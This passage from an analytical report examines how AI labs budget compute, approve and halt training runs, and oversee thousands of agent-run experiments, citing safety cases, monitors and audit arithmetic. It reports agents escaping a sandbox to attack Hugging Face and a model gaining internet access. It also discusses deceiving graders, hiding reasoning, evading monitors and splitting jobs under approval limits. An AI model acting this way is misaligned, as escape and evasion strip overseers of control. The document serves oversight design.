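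This result depends heavily on the inputs. Replacing threefold efficiency growth with tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% exceeds. But if research effort now grows fivefold a year, as the recent surge in agents makes plausible, the threshold rises to about 23%. The staff estimates have also risen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model told METR they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. If the newer model is fewer than about five index points ahead of the older one, that doubling would exceed 15% a point. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, but a developer could run the same calculation with its private data.

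An acceleration might also be short. If two processes each use half of a training run's compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute one of them needs, the run becomes nearly twice as efficient. Further gains then stall until the other process improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A budget-holder who saw one might wrongly conclude that chips no longer mattered.

### Dividing the budget

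Executives first set the total compute budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a company that held its total steady would soon fall far behind its rivals in computing. Money and local politics limit the total. Developers pay for most of their computing with investors' money, and local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

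Executives then divide the total between research and serving customers. Customers bring in revenue to buy more chips, so giving them more compute now can lead to a larger research budget next year. Many of the same chips can do either job, so compute can easily shift from one use to the other. If a company limits research to 40% of its chips but lets researchers borrow idle customer capacity at night, the real research share could be well above 40%.

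Research compute has to cover experiments, final training runs and the agents that do research. By an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a rule requiring approval only for final runs would have covered about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The agents' portion has changed fastest. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started below 1%. No laboratory has published how much of its research spending goes to running agents, which outsiders would need to know to tell whether chips are moving from experiments to AI labour.

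Companies also split compute between safety and capability work. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety work, according to Mint. Of the compute that AI agents directed, about 12% went to safety projects. The 12% figure doesn't show how much research the agents directed.

The two percentages imply that agents directed at most about half of the research compute that week. If they had directed 60%, their safety projects alone would have used 7.2% of the total (12% of 60%), which is more than the 6% Anthropic reported for all safety work. If they directed a quarter, about 4% of the remaining compute went to safety.

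Business Today reports that Anthropic calls the shares conservative and considers compute an imperfect measure of safety effort, since some safety research depends more on expert staff than on chips. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists what counts as safety work, including alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability (studying how they work inside) and evaluation. Some evaluations also improve the product, so a company could raise its safety share by relabelling them. Forkast, a trade news site, describes the 20% overhead from OpenAI's monitoring of Astra as permanent. A company's published share could also change a great deal depending on whether it counts such overhead as safety compute or as part of running the model.

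A single week's figures can also mislead, because a large training run changes the total. If safety work uses 6 of 100 chips and a new run adds 50, the safety share drops to 4% although nobody has cut safety work. According to The Indian Express, one unreleased Anthropic model finished training in July, so the sample week may have overlapped with a large run. A company that wants to make a firm commitment could promise safety work a minimum number of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) as well as a percentage.

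### When a restriction frees chips

The last split is between model generations. The clearest public example of the effect of limiting one is OpenAI's August 7 restriction on Astra. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, Astra-class computing fell by 59.2% in a week, while a 17.2% rise in other models' computing offset about 85% of the loss.

These percentages are enough to work out how large Astra was. Call its share of the computing before the restriction *a*. The increase in other models' computing equals 85% of Astra's loss:

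0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

This gives *a* ≈ 0.25, so Astra-class models held about a quarter of the analysed workload. For every 1,000 chips, the change looks roughly like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

Astra's share of computing dropped from about a quarter to about a tenth, but total computing fell by only about 2%. There was no cap on the total, and 128 of the 151 freed chips were soon in use for other models.

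The figures cover one week of one kind of work. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown of OpenAI's container service, so some of the growth in other models' computing might have happened anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution, and adds that staff described finding other uses for the chips. It also says that Astra's computing had already fallen before August 7 and that most of what remained was for testing new safeguards, so some of the 151 chips may have been used for safety work before the restriction.

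The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the episode as a measure of what a restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. A company that resented a restriction would have more reason to look for other uses for its chips.

When a restriction on research frees chips, someone has to decide where they go, or they will go to whichever team is next in the queue. The company could leave them idle, which is expensive but slows research, or move them to safety work. Fist, Khan and colleagues favour something close to the second option in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If automated research crosses a danger threshold, they want governments to give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. But safety teams may not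 be able to use many more chips at once if they are short of expert staff. The company could also give the chips to customers, which would slow research now but bring in money for more chips later. The restriction should name the person who will choose between these options and set a date for the choice.

### How the limit weakens, and what the records show

A firm compute budget can become a weaker limit even if the number of chips stays the same, most commonly because efficiency improves. If a team with 900 chips cuts the computing its tests need by a third, it can run 50% more tests with no change in its budget report. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect with a fixed number of chips. AI-made software improvements let each chip supply more research labour, so "effective compute" keeps rising.

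That model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not those used for experiments. Whitfill and Wu suggest why experiments may benefit less. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the main model, better algorithms improve both, and the company can still run only the same number of experiments.

To detect efficiency gains, a company can rerun the same reference task every quarter and record the chip-hours it takes. The task could be training a small model to a fixed score. If the chip-hours fall by a third, a limit of 900 chips allows as much of that work as 1,350 did before. Someone has to decide whether to lower the limit to 600 or accept the faster pace. Experiments finished per chip-hour are a useful second measure, though a team can inflate them by running smaller experiments.

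Compute use can also drift from the budget when agents schedule their own jobs. Suppose any job above 1,000 chip-hours needs a person's approval, and an agent starts 40 jobs of 900 chip-hours each. It has used 36,000 chip-hours without approval, though it may not have been trying to avoid the rule. The job log would show a cluster of jobs just below the limit, all started by the same agent. But if the log records only the name of the person whose account the agent used, the jobs will appear to be that person's own. The scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to chips) should record which agent started each job, any agent that started that agent, and the person responsible, and it should charge all of the jobs to that person's allowance.

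Unauthorised use is harder to find, because whoever is responsible may leave no entry in the job log. An auditor can compare the log with other records, such as chip activity readings, electricity meters and bills. For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips has 1,680,000 chip-hours available in a week. If the scheduler accounts for 1,450,000, and idle time and repairs for another 150,000, then 80,000 chip-hours are unexplained, equivalent to about 476 chips running all week. The cause may be a faulty sensor or a badly labelled test, but someone should find out which jobs, if any, used those hours.

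This comparison works only if the agents can't alter all of the records. After an incident like the July compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure, logs stored on that infrastructure are suspect. At least one record, such as the electricity reading, should be kept on a system that no research agent can reach.

The comparison would also miss unauthorised work inside an approved job. An agent with 100 chips for an evaluation might use 20 of them to train something else, and the totals would still match. Finding this means checking what a job produced. Warning signs include saved model weights from a job that was only supposed to run tests, a job that took far longer than similar ones, or network traffic that the job's purpose doesn't explain. Monitors that check each action can help. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks all agent actions on Anthropic's most-used internal platform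 before they take effect, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. But a monitor that checks one action at a time may approve a thousand harmless-looking jobs that together exceed a budget.

A company that limits only its own data centres can still rent chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Renting may get harder if those developers take a larger share, as Epoch AI thinks they may within a few years. A limit should cover rented chips and those of partners and subsidiaries as well as the company's own. Extra rentals would show up as new cloud accounts, rising payments to providers, and large transfers of data or model weights to outside addresses. An AI agent with a payment card or a cloud password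 could also rent chips, so small accounts that nobody recognises should be checked. With the developer's permission, an auditor can ask cloud providers how many chip-hours they billed the developer and compare the answer with the developer's own total.

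## Approving and stopping a large training run

Once a company has its chips, someone has to decide whether to commit a large share of them to one training run. People have a better chance of refusing here than at most steps, because a large run is slow, expensive and hard to hide. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said as early as 2024 that pretraining needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. Managers have time to study the proposal before the run starts and to change their minds while it continues. Stopping doesn't have to waste the work already done, because staff can restart from a checkpoint.

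### What company policies require before training

Most large developers have a frontier safety policy stating which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that these policies set conditions for halting development, as well as deployment, when safeguards are too weak. Developers typically test a model during training and before and after deployment. They can't test it before training starts, so they have to decide whether to start a run based on forecasts from smaller runs and earlier models.

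OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels of dangerous ability. A model rated High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model rated Critical could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, but it needs them during development only if the model is Critical. This rule would let a model rated High for AI self-improvement continue training without extra safeguards until OpenAI wanted to deploy it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would update the framework to cover training and deployment together.

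OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with California and European Union law. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so a training run whose model is never deployed would mostly fall outside the framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but a rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition could apply most of the time.

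Google DeepMind puts its main check after training. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company conducts a safety review before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level", its term for a dangerous degree of ability. It extended the review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### A safety case for the run

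A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to both developing and deploying a model, and counts training as part of development.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes AI systems behave in ways that are hard to predict, and AI developers may not be able to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its own process.

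卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure in detail:

1. The training team writes the safety case. It explains how the team will train the model to behave well, how it will contain the model, and how it will monitor it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
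3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. The run starts under live monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly found security flaw, the company puts its plan for pausing all affected runs into effect.
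6. After a serious incident, investigators look for the root cause, and the company publishes what they found.

The evidence in step 1 is the hardest part. Suppose the team claims that model B can't reach the internet during training. It might support this with a network diagram and the results of a red-team exercise, in which people or agents try to break out. But the red team can only use models that already exist. If, halfway through the run, model B becomes better at hacking than those models, the evidence no longer supports the claim. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by having red teams use checkpoints from the frontier run itself. A careful approver would also sign off on the run only up to a given checkpoint, then ask for new evidence.

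The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists other evidence that the team should produce. Agents and people should both review the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating. The team should track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which the run is blocked. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model that earns rewards for its written reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. The team should store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them.

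The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a team could start a months-long pretraining run without a safety case and face the first veto only after spending most of the money. Pretraining creates much of the ability that later safeguards have to control, though there is some logic to leaving it out, since a model does not use tools to act in the world while it learns to predict text.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the proposal miles ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implements it, but doubts that following every item would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. A list of known problems can't reassure anyone about problems that nobody has thought of. thezvi also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it.

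### Who can refuse

At OpenAI, only senior managers have a veto. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse isn't limited to one level of management. Of the posts listed in step 3, only the head of safety has safety as the main job, and the other leaders want the next model to succeed.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI proposes to hold the leaders responsible for a run accountable for its safety case and any incident response, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but it could also give them a reason to classify an incident as minor, so someone else should decide how serious it was.

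Two OpenAI bodies rank above the managers, a Safety Advisory Group of staff and a Safety and Security Committee on its foundation's board. OpenAI says that it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, that the advisory group "may" review these decisions, and that the board committee may oversee them. Neither body has a clear duty to approve each run. Under the September guidelines, the committee would at least have access to every safety case, and auditors would have enough access to check a safety case.

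Written dissent also depends on staff feeling safe to disagree. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say OpenAI punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, and that their dismissal has had a chilling effect on colleagues. OpenAI denies this and says they broke rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but a colleague might hesitate to write a harsh dissent whichever account is true. An auditor could ask to see recent dissents and check whether any changed a run.

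Courts might also be able to stop a developer. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT development until a third party had approved its safeguards. thezvi reports that some commentators doubted the case on free-speech grounds.

### What people check while it runs

OpenAI tightened its monitoring before it published the guidelines. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that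 it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

This rule is strong because uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas in many approval systems work continues until someone proves there is a problem. The main difficulty is false alarms. If a run produces 200,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff would get 200 false alerts a day. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 100 hours, or about 12 people's full working day. Automated investigators would have to remove most of these alerts before they reached staff.

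IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload from producing further model output within 35 seconds of someone ordering a stop. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to write their own off switch.

### July: nine days to discovery

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for help with the test. The attack took place from July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

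So about nine days passed between the start of the attack and the company's discovery of it. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* describes how the agents first had to find a way out through OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the full delay was probably longer. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

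Nine days would be quick for many corporate investigations, but agents can do a lot of work in that time. The table shows how much 100 agents could do before someone stopped them, assuming they run day and night and work no faster than people.

| Time until the stop | Agent work done | In eight-hour workdays |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days, as in July | 21,600 hours | 2,700 |
| 1 hour, if OpenAI takes both 30-minute periods in full | 100 hours | 12.5 |
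| 35 seconds, once someone gives the order | About 1 hour | 0.1 |

The first row is equivalent to more than ten years of work for one person. That is too high if most agents stopped after July 13, and too low if they worked faster than people. Either way, the time taken to notice a problem matters far more than the time taken to press the button. Control Room would have made little difference before July 20, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

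After the discovery, OpenAI shut down its container service and paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a workload could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It later restored a narrower, more secure way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work when moving to more secure environments. A significant number of jobs using its Astra model were still waiting for upgraded environments, and computing had moved to other models. OpenAI restarted the largest run on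 August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Restarting workloads one at a time is better than restarting everything on a set date, because someone has to review each job and can leave the doubtful ones off. It also lets the work with the best safeguards restart first, which gives the other teams a reason to fix theirs.

### September: eleven days offline

Some routes to the internet remained open after the July clean-up. On September 20, a research model in training exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their internal use with tools.

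During the 11-day halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The company had kept some connections after the July incident for functions such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found ways to escape sandboxes and move between systems. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training on October 1, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

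As a condition of the restart, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company plans to continue this way until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would be. Whoever decides whether to reconnect the models will therefore have no published test to apply.

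Outsiders had little chance to influence the restart because OpenAI announced it on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

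### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

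Amodei published no list of tests that Anthropic has to pass. A test such as "a red team fails to steal the weights in four weeks of trying" would let an auditor check whether Anthropic had met its own standard. Without such tests, the person who wants to start training can also decide what counts as satisfactory.

The delay applied to pretraining, and other work continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 but held back general release of some newer models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on its successors.

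Tech Trenches' main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining starts. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in a share prospectus on October 26, where it said it had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, the prospectus makes it more likely that Anthropic really moved the run, but it can't show how long the run would have waited anyway for chips, data or engineers.

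### Sunk cost and rivals

The same cost that makes a large run visible also makes it hard to stop late. Suppose a run uses 50,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour, which costs $2.4 million a day and $216 million in total. On day 80, a monitor finds that the model has started to deceive its graders. The company has spent $192 million and needs another $24 million to finish. The $192 million is gone whatever the research lead decides, so it shouldn't affect her choice. But finishing the model for only $24 million more is tempting, so stopping is much harder than it would have been on day 1. Before the run starts, the leaders should therefore write down what would make them stop it.

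Parts of a stopped project can also be reused. thezvi quotes a report that OpenAI hopes to use the base model of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for further reinforcement learning. This may be reasonable if the faults found in testing, including deception, came from training done after the base model, but faults from the base model itself could return. OpenAI's guidelines would help because they call for teams to track every later use of a misaligned model, including generating data or grading other models. Reusing the base model should require a new safety case.

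Competition also puts pressure on developers not to delay. According to Amodei, American developers are close to one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half the lead. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt it competitively. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, questioned whether cutting data centres off from the internet was worth the burden for a company acting alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he thought it would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres. OpenAI went ahead with the measure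 a few weeks later.

Executives may not slow down even when they believe the industry should. On September 16, OpenAI said the industry could not responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. It halted its most capable models only after the escape four days later.

Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic, whose shares closed 15.9% higher the day it announced the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the delay.

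A developer could make a delay checkable without publishing its plans. Before postponing a run, it could give an independent auditor the original start date, the number of chips reserved and the conditions for starting. The auditor could later compare these with the scheduler's records and check when the run began, who approved it and whether the developer had met its conditions.

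## Approving experiments when agents start thousands of them

Managers can think carefully about each large training run because a company starts few of them. Agents can start thousands of small experiments in a week. Each uses little compute, and stopping any one of them would change almost nothing, but together they largely determine the design of the next model.

Suppose agents look for ways to make model B cheaper to run, and people approve 30 small changes over a few months. Each change shortens the model's written reasoning by 2%, which looks harmless to anyone reviewing it. After all 30, the reasoning is about 45% shorter (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55), so monitors that read it have much less text to check, even though nobody decided to make model B harder to monitor. Lermen (2026) warns in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that an automated researcher optimising for efficiency may well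 adopt methods that make a model's reasoning less readable.

A small experiment can also do harm while it runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test, not working on a large training run. A laboratory needs both a monitor that blocks dangerous commands and a committee that reviews changes to model B, because the monitor would not have detected the 30 small changes to the model and the committee would have met too late to stop the attack.

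### What Anthropic's August figures imply

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. They made more than 1 billion decisions that month, or about one every 80 seconds for each agent. These decisions were steps taken by agents, not human approvals. A monitor screens each action in advance, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

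A separate system later reads transcripts, the records of what agents did. Mint reports that the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. The table estimates how many full-time staff it would take to check more, assuming a 40-hour week and a set time per item.

| What people would check | Items a week | Time each | Full-time staff |
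|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent decision | 226 million | 1 second | 1,570 |
| Every flagged transcript | 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1,250 |
| Every blocked decision | 4,800 | 30 minutes | 60 |
| Every case that now reaches people | 50 | 30 minutes | Less than 1 |

People cannot approve every decision. Even at one second each, approvals would occupy more than 1,500 people, and nobody can judge an experiment in a second. Reviewing only the blocked decisions is much more manageable, and most of them probably need less than 30 minutes.

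Thirty minutes may also be too long for a flagged transcript. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The 226 million decisions would then average only two to five per transcript, unless the two counts cover different agents. If most transcripts are that short, five minutes each might be enough, and about 210 people could read everything the system flags. A large developer could afford that, but each person would have to read nearly 100 transcripts a day and might soon stop reading closely.

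Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists Anthropic's three measures for this monitoring: coverage, latency (how quickly the check happens) and escalation rate (how often the system passes something on for review). None of them measures what the monitors miss. The figure of 50 cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the system always sends people its top 50 cases, the figure would stay the same however many serious cases there were.

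Bodkin and colleagues describe a test, proposed by Chan and colleagues, of how often people see an AI system's attempts to subvert research. The developer directs an AI system to make such attempts, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether the usual monitors catch them. If 10 of 200 planted attempts reached a person, the developer could estimate that people see about 5% of such attempts.

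Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would together write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time researchers reading 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents would produce roughly 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. Lermen expects the ratio to reach about a million to one by 2030 if the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity.

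The assumed writing speed is probably too high for current agents. At one decision every 80 seconds, each of Anthropic's agents would have to write 80,000 tokens per decision to reach it. But even at a fiftieth of that speed, 10,000 agents would write about 200 times as much as the thousand researchers could read. People will therefore rely on summaries and samples, and a developer has to choose which parts of the agents' output people still check directly.

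### Where agents still need people

Agents do well when someone else has defined success. In Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones, agents recovered 97% of the performance gap and two people recovered 23%. The percentage comes from this formula:

Gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the weak supervisor alone scored 60 points (the floor) and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80 (the ceiling), the people's method would have scored about 64.6 and the agents' method 79.4.

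The agents worked for 800 hours in total, and the two people worked for about a week, or roughly 80 hours between them. The people recovered more of the gap per hour, though the last part of a gap is usually harder to close than the first. The agents' advantage was that many could work at once and share findings. Twenty agents could finish 800 hours of work in under two days. Computing for the whole project cost $18,000, or about $22.50 per hour of agent time.

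People had already chosen the problem and the scoring rubric, so approving each run would have added little. A reviewer who compared each run with the rubric would not have foreseen that the method would transfer poorly to production-scale models, because the runs did what the rubric rewarded.

Many research questions have no ready-made score. Suppose agents investigate why a model gives worse answers in long conversations. They write all the code, run every experiment without errors and conclude that the training data caused the problem. But the two models they compared differed in size as well as training data, so the experiments can't support that conclusion.

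An approver who checked only that the code ran and the project stayed within budget would approve this work. Spotting the unfair comparison would require someone who knows the field to read the results.

Agents still have difficulty starting runs. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. This suggests that people there still step in at many launches. Anthropic staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, according to thezvi. Stepping in gives people a chance to notice a bad experiment, but they will do so less often as agents improve. At OpenAI, the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. A developer that relies on people stepping in could lose its main check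 on small runs without anyone deciding to remove it.

### Six ways to approve small runs

The table compares six ways for people to control small experiments without approving each one.

| Scheme | What a person approves | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project budget | Total chips for a project | Agents can work without waiting | It doesn't limit what they test |
| Size limit | Each run above a set size | A few approvals cover most of the computing | A dangerous run can be small |
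| Pre-approved classes | Types of experiment | Reviewers can concentrate on risky subjects | Someone can mislabel a run |
| Random sampling | A few runs, after they finish | Any run might face a check | It rarely finds rare problems |
| Automated review with escalation | Cases that the reviewing system passes on | It covers every run within seconds | People don't see what the system misses |
| Sign-off at merging | Each change to the main training run | Few decisions, all about the next model | It comes too late to prevent harm during an experiment |

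Project budgets and size limits are the easiest to enforce, because the scheduler can count chips. They work best against waste and experiments that are almost large enough to be training runs. But many dangerous experiments need little compute. For example, testing whether an agent can get around a monitor may take an hour on one chip.

Laboratories can deal with this by sorting experiments by subject and approving some classes in advance. A laboratory might let agents freely test learning rates (how much a model changes after each batch of examples) on models below a certain size. It might require a person's approval for any run, however small, that changes scoring code, monitoring, agents' permissions, the readability of a model's reasoning, or its hacking ability. Someone other than the agent proposing the run should assign the class, and a run that fits no class should go to a person.

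Approving a class of experiments may not count as approving each experiment in it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". A manager who approves "tests of data mixtures" in January hasn't seen the mixture that an agent finds in March. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. By that standard, approving a class allows agents to explore, but someone still has to understand the result before the company uses it.

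Random sampling is useful for finding common problems. If a share *p* of runs has a problem, and a reviewer checks *n* runs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use the same reasoning for their audits of whether staff understand their work. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Problems in small runs may be much rarer. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer needs to check about 2,300 to have a 90% chance of finding a bad one. So a small sample can show whether researchers routinely skip a safety step, but it will probably miss a single act of sabotage. The calculation assumes that the reviewer would recognise the problem.

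Automated review is the only scheme in the table that examines the content of every run. Lermen objects that it needs a reliable, well-aligned overseer, and building one is an unsolved goal of alignment research. This objection is strongest when agents are deliberately deceptive. An ordinary program can still block an agent from opening a forbidden network connection, even if nobody can be sure what the agent intends.

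Sign-off at merging works because most experiments produce nothing to merge. Ten thousand runs might yield a dozen proposed changes to the main training run, few enough for a person to study. Merging is also the last point at which a flaw is inexpensive to fix. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws that reach a trained model may go undetected, and that they are costly to fix because the developer has to retrain the model.

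### A laboratory with 10,000 runs a week

Each scheme misses something, so a laboratory would probably combine them. For example, a laboratory's agents might start 10,000 runs a week across 40 projects, using 750,000 chip-hours in total. If 100 of these runs exceed 1,000 chip-hours and average 4,000 each, those 100 use just over half of the computing.

If people spent half an hour approving each run, they would need 5,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 125 people. The laboratory instead uses this combination:

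| Check | Items a week | Time each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project budgets, set every quarter | About 3 | 1 hour | 3 |
| Runs above 1,000 chip-hours | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 |
| Smaller runs on sensitive subjects | 150 | 30 minutes | 75 |
| Runs that automated review escalates | 40 | 30 minutes | 20 |
| Random sample of the other runs | 60 | 45 minutes | 45 |
| Changes to model B's main training run | 12 | 8 hours | 96 |
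| **Total** | | | **289** |

About seven people could do this work. They would look at 350 individual runs, or 3.5% of the total, and spend a third of their time on the 12 changes that could affect model B. Large or sensitive runs wait until a person answers. If the request expires unread, the run doesn't start, because otherwise runs could go ahead without approval whenever a reviewer was away.

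One week, the agents on a data project test 300 filters for removing low-quality web pages from model B's training data. Each test uses 20 chip-hours, so the whole search uses 6,000 chip-hours, well within the project's budget. No run is large or on a sensitive subject, and automated review finds nothing wrong. There is an 85% chance that the random sample includes at least one of the 300 runs, but any sampled run would look like an ordinary filter test.

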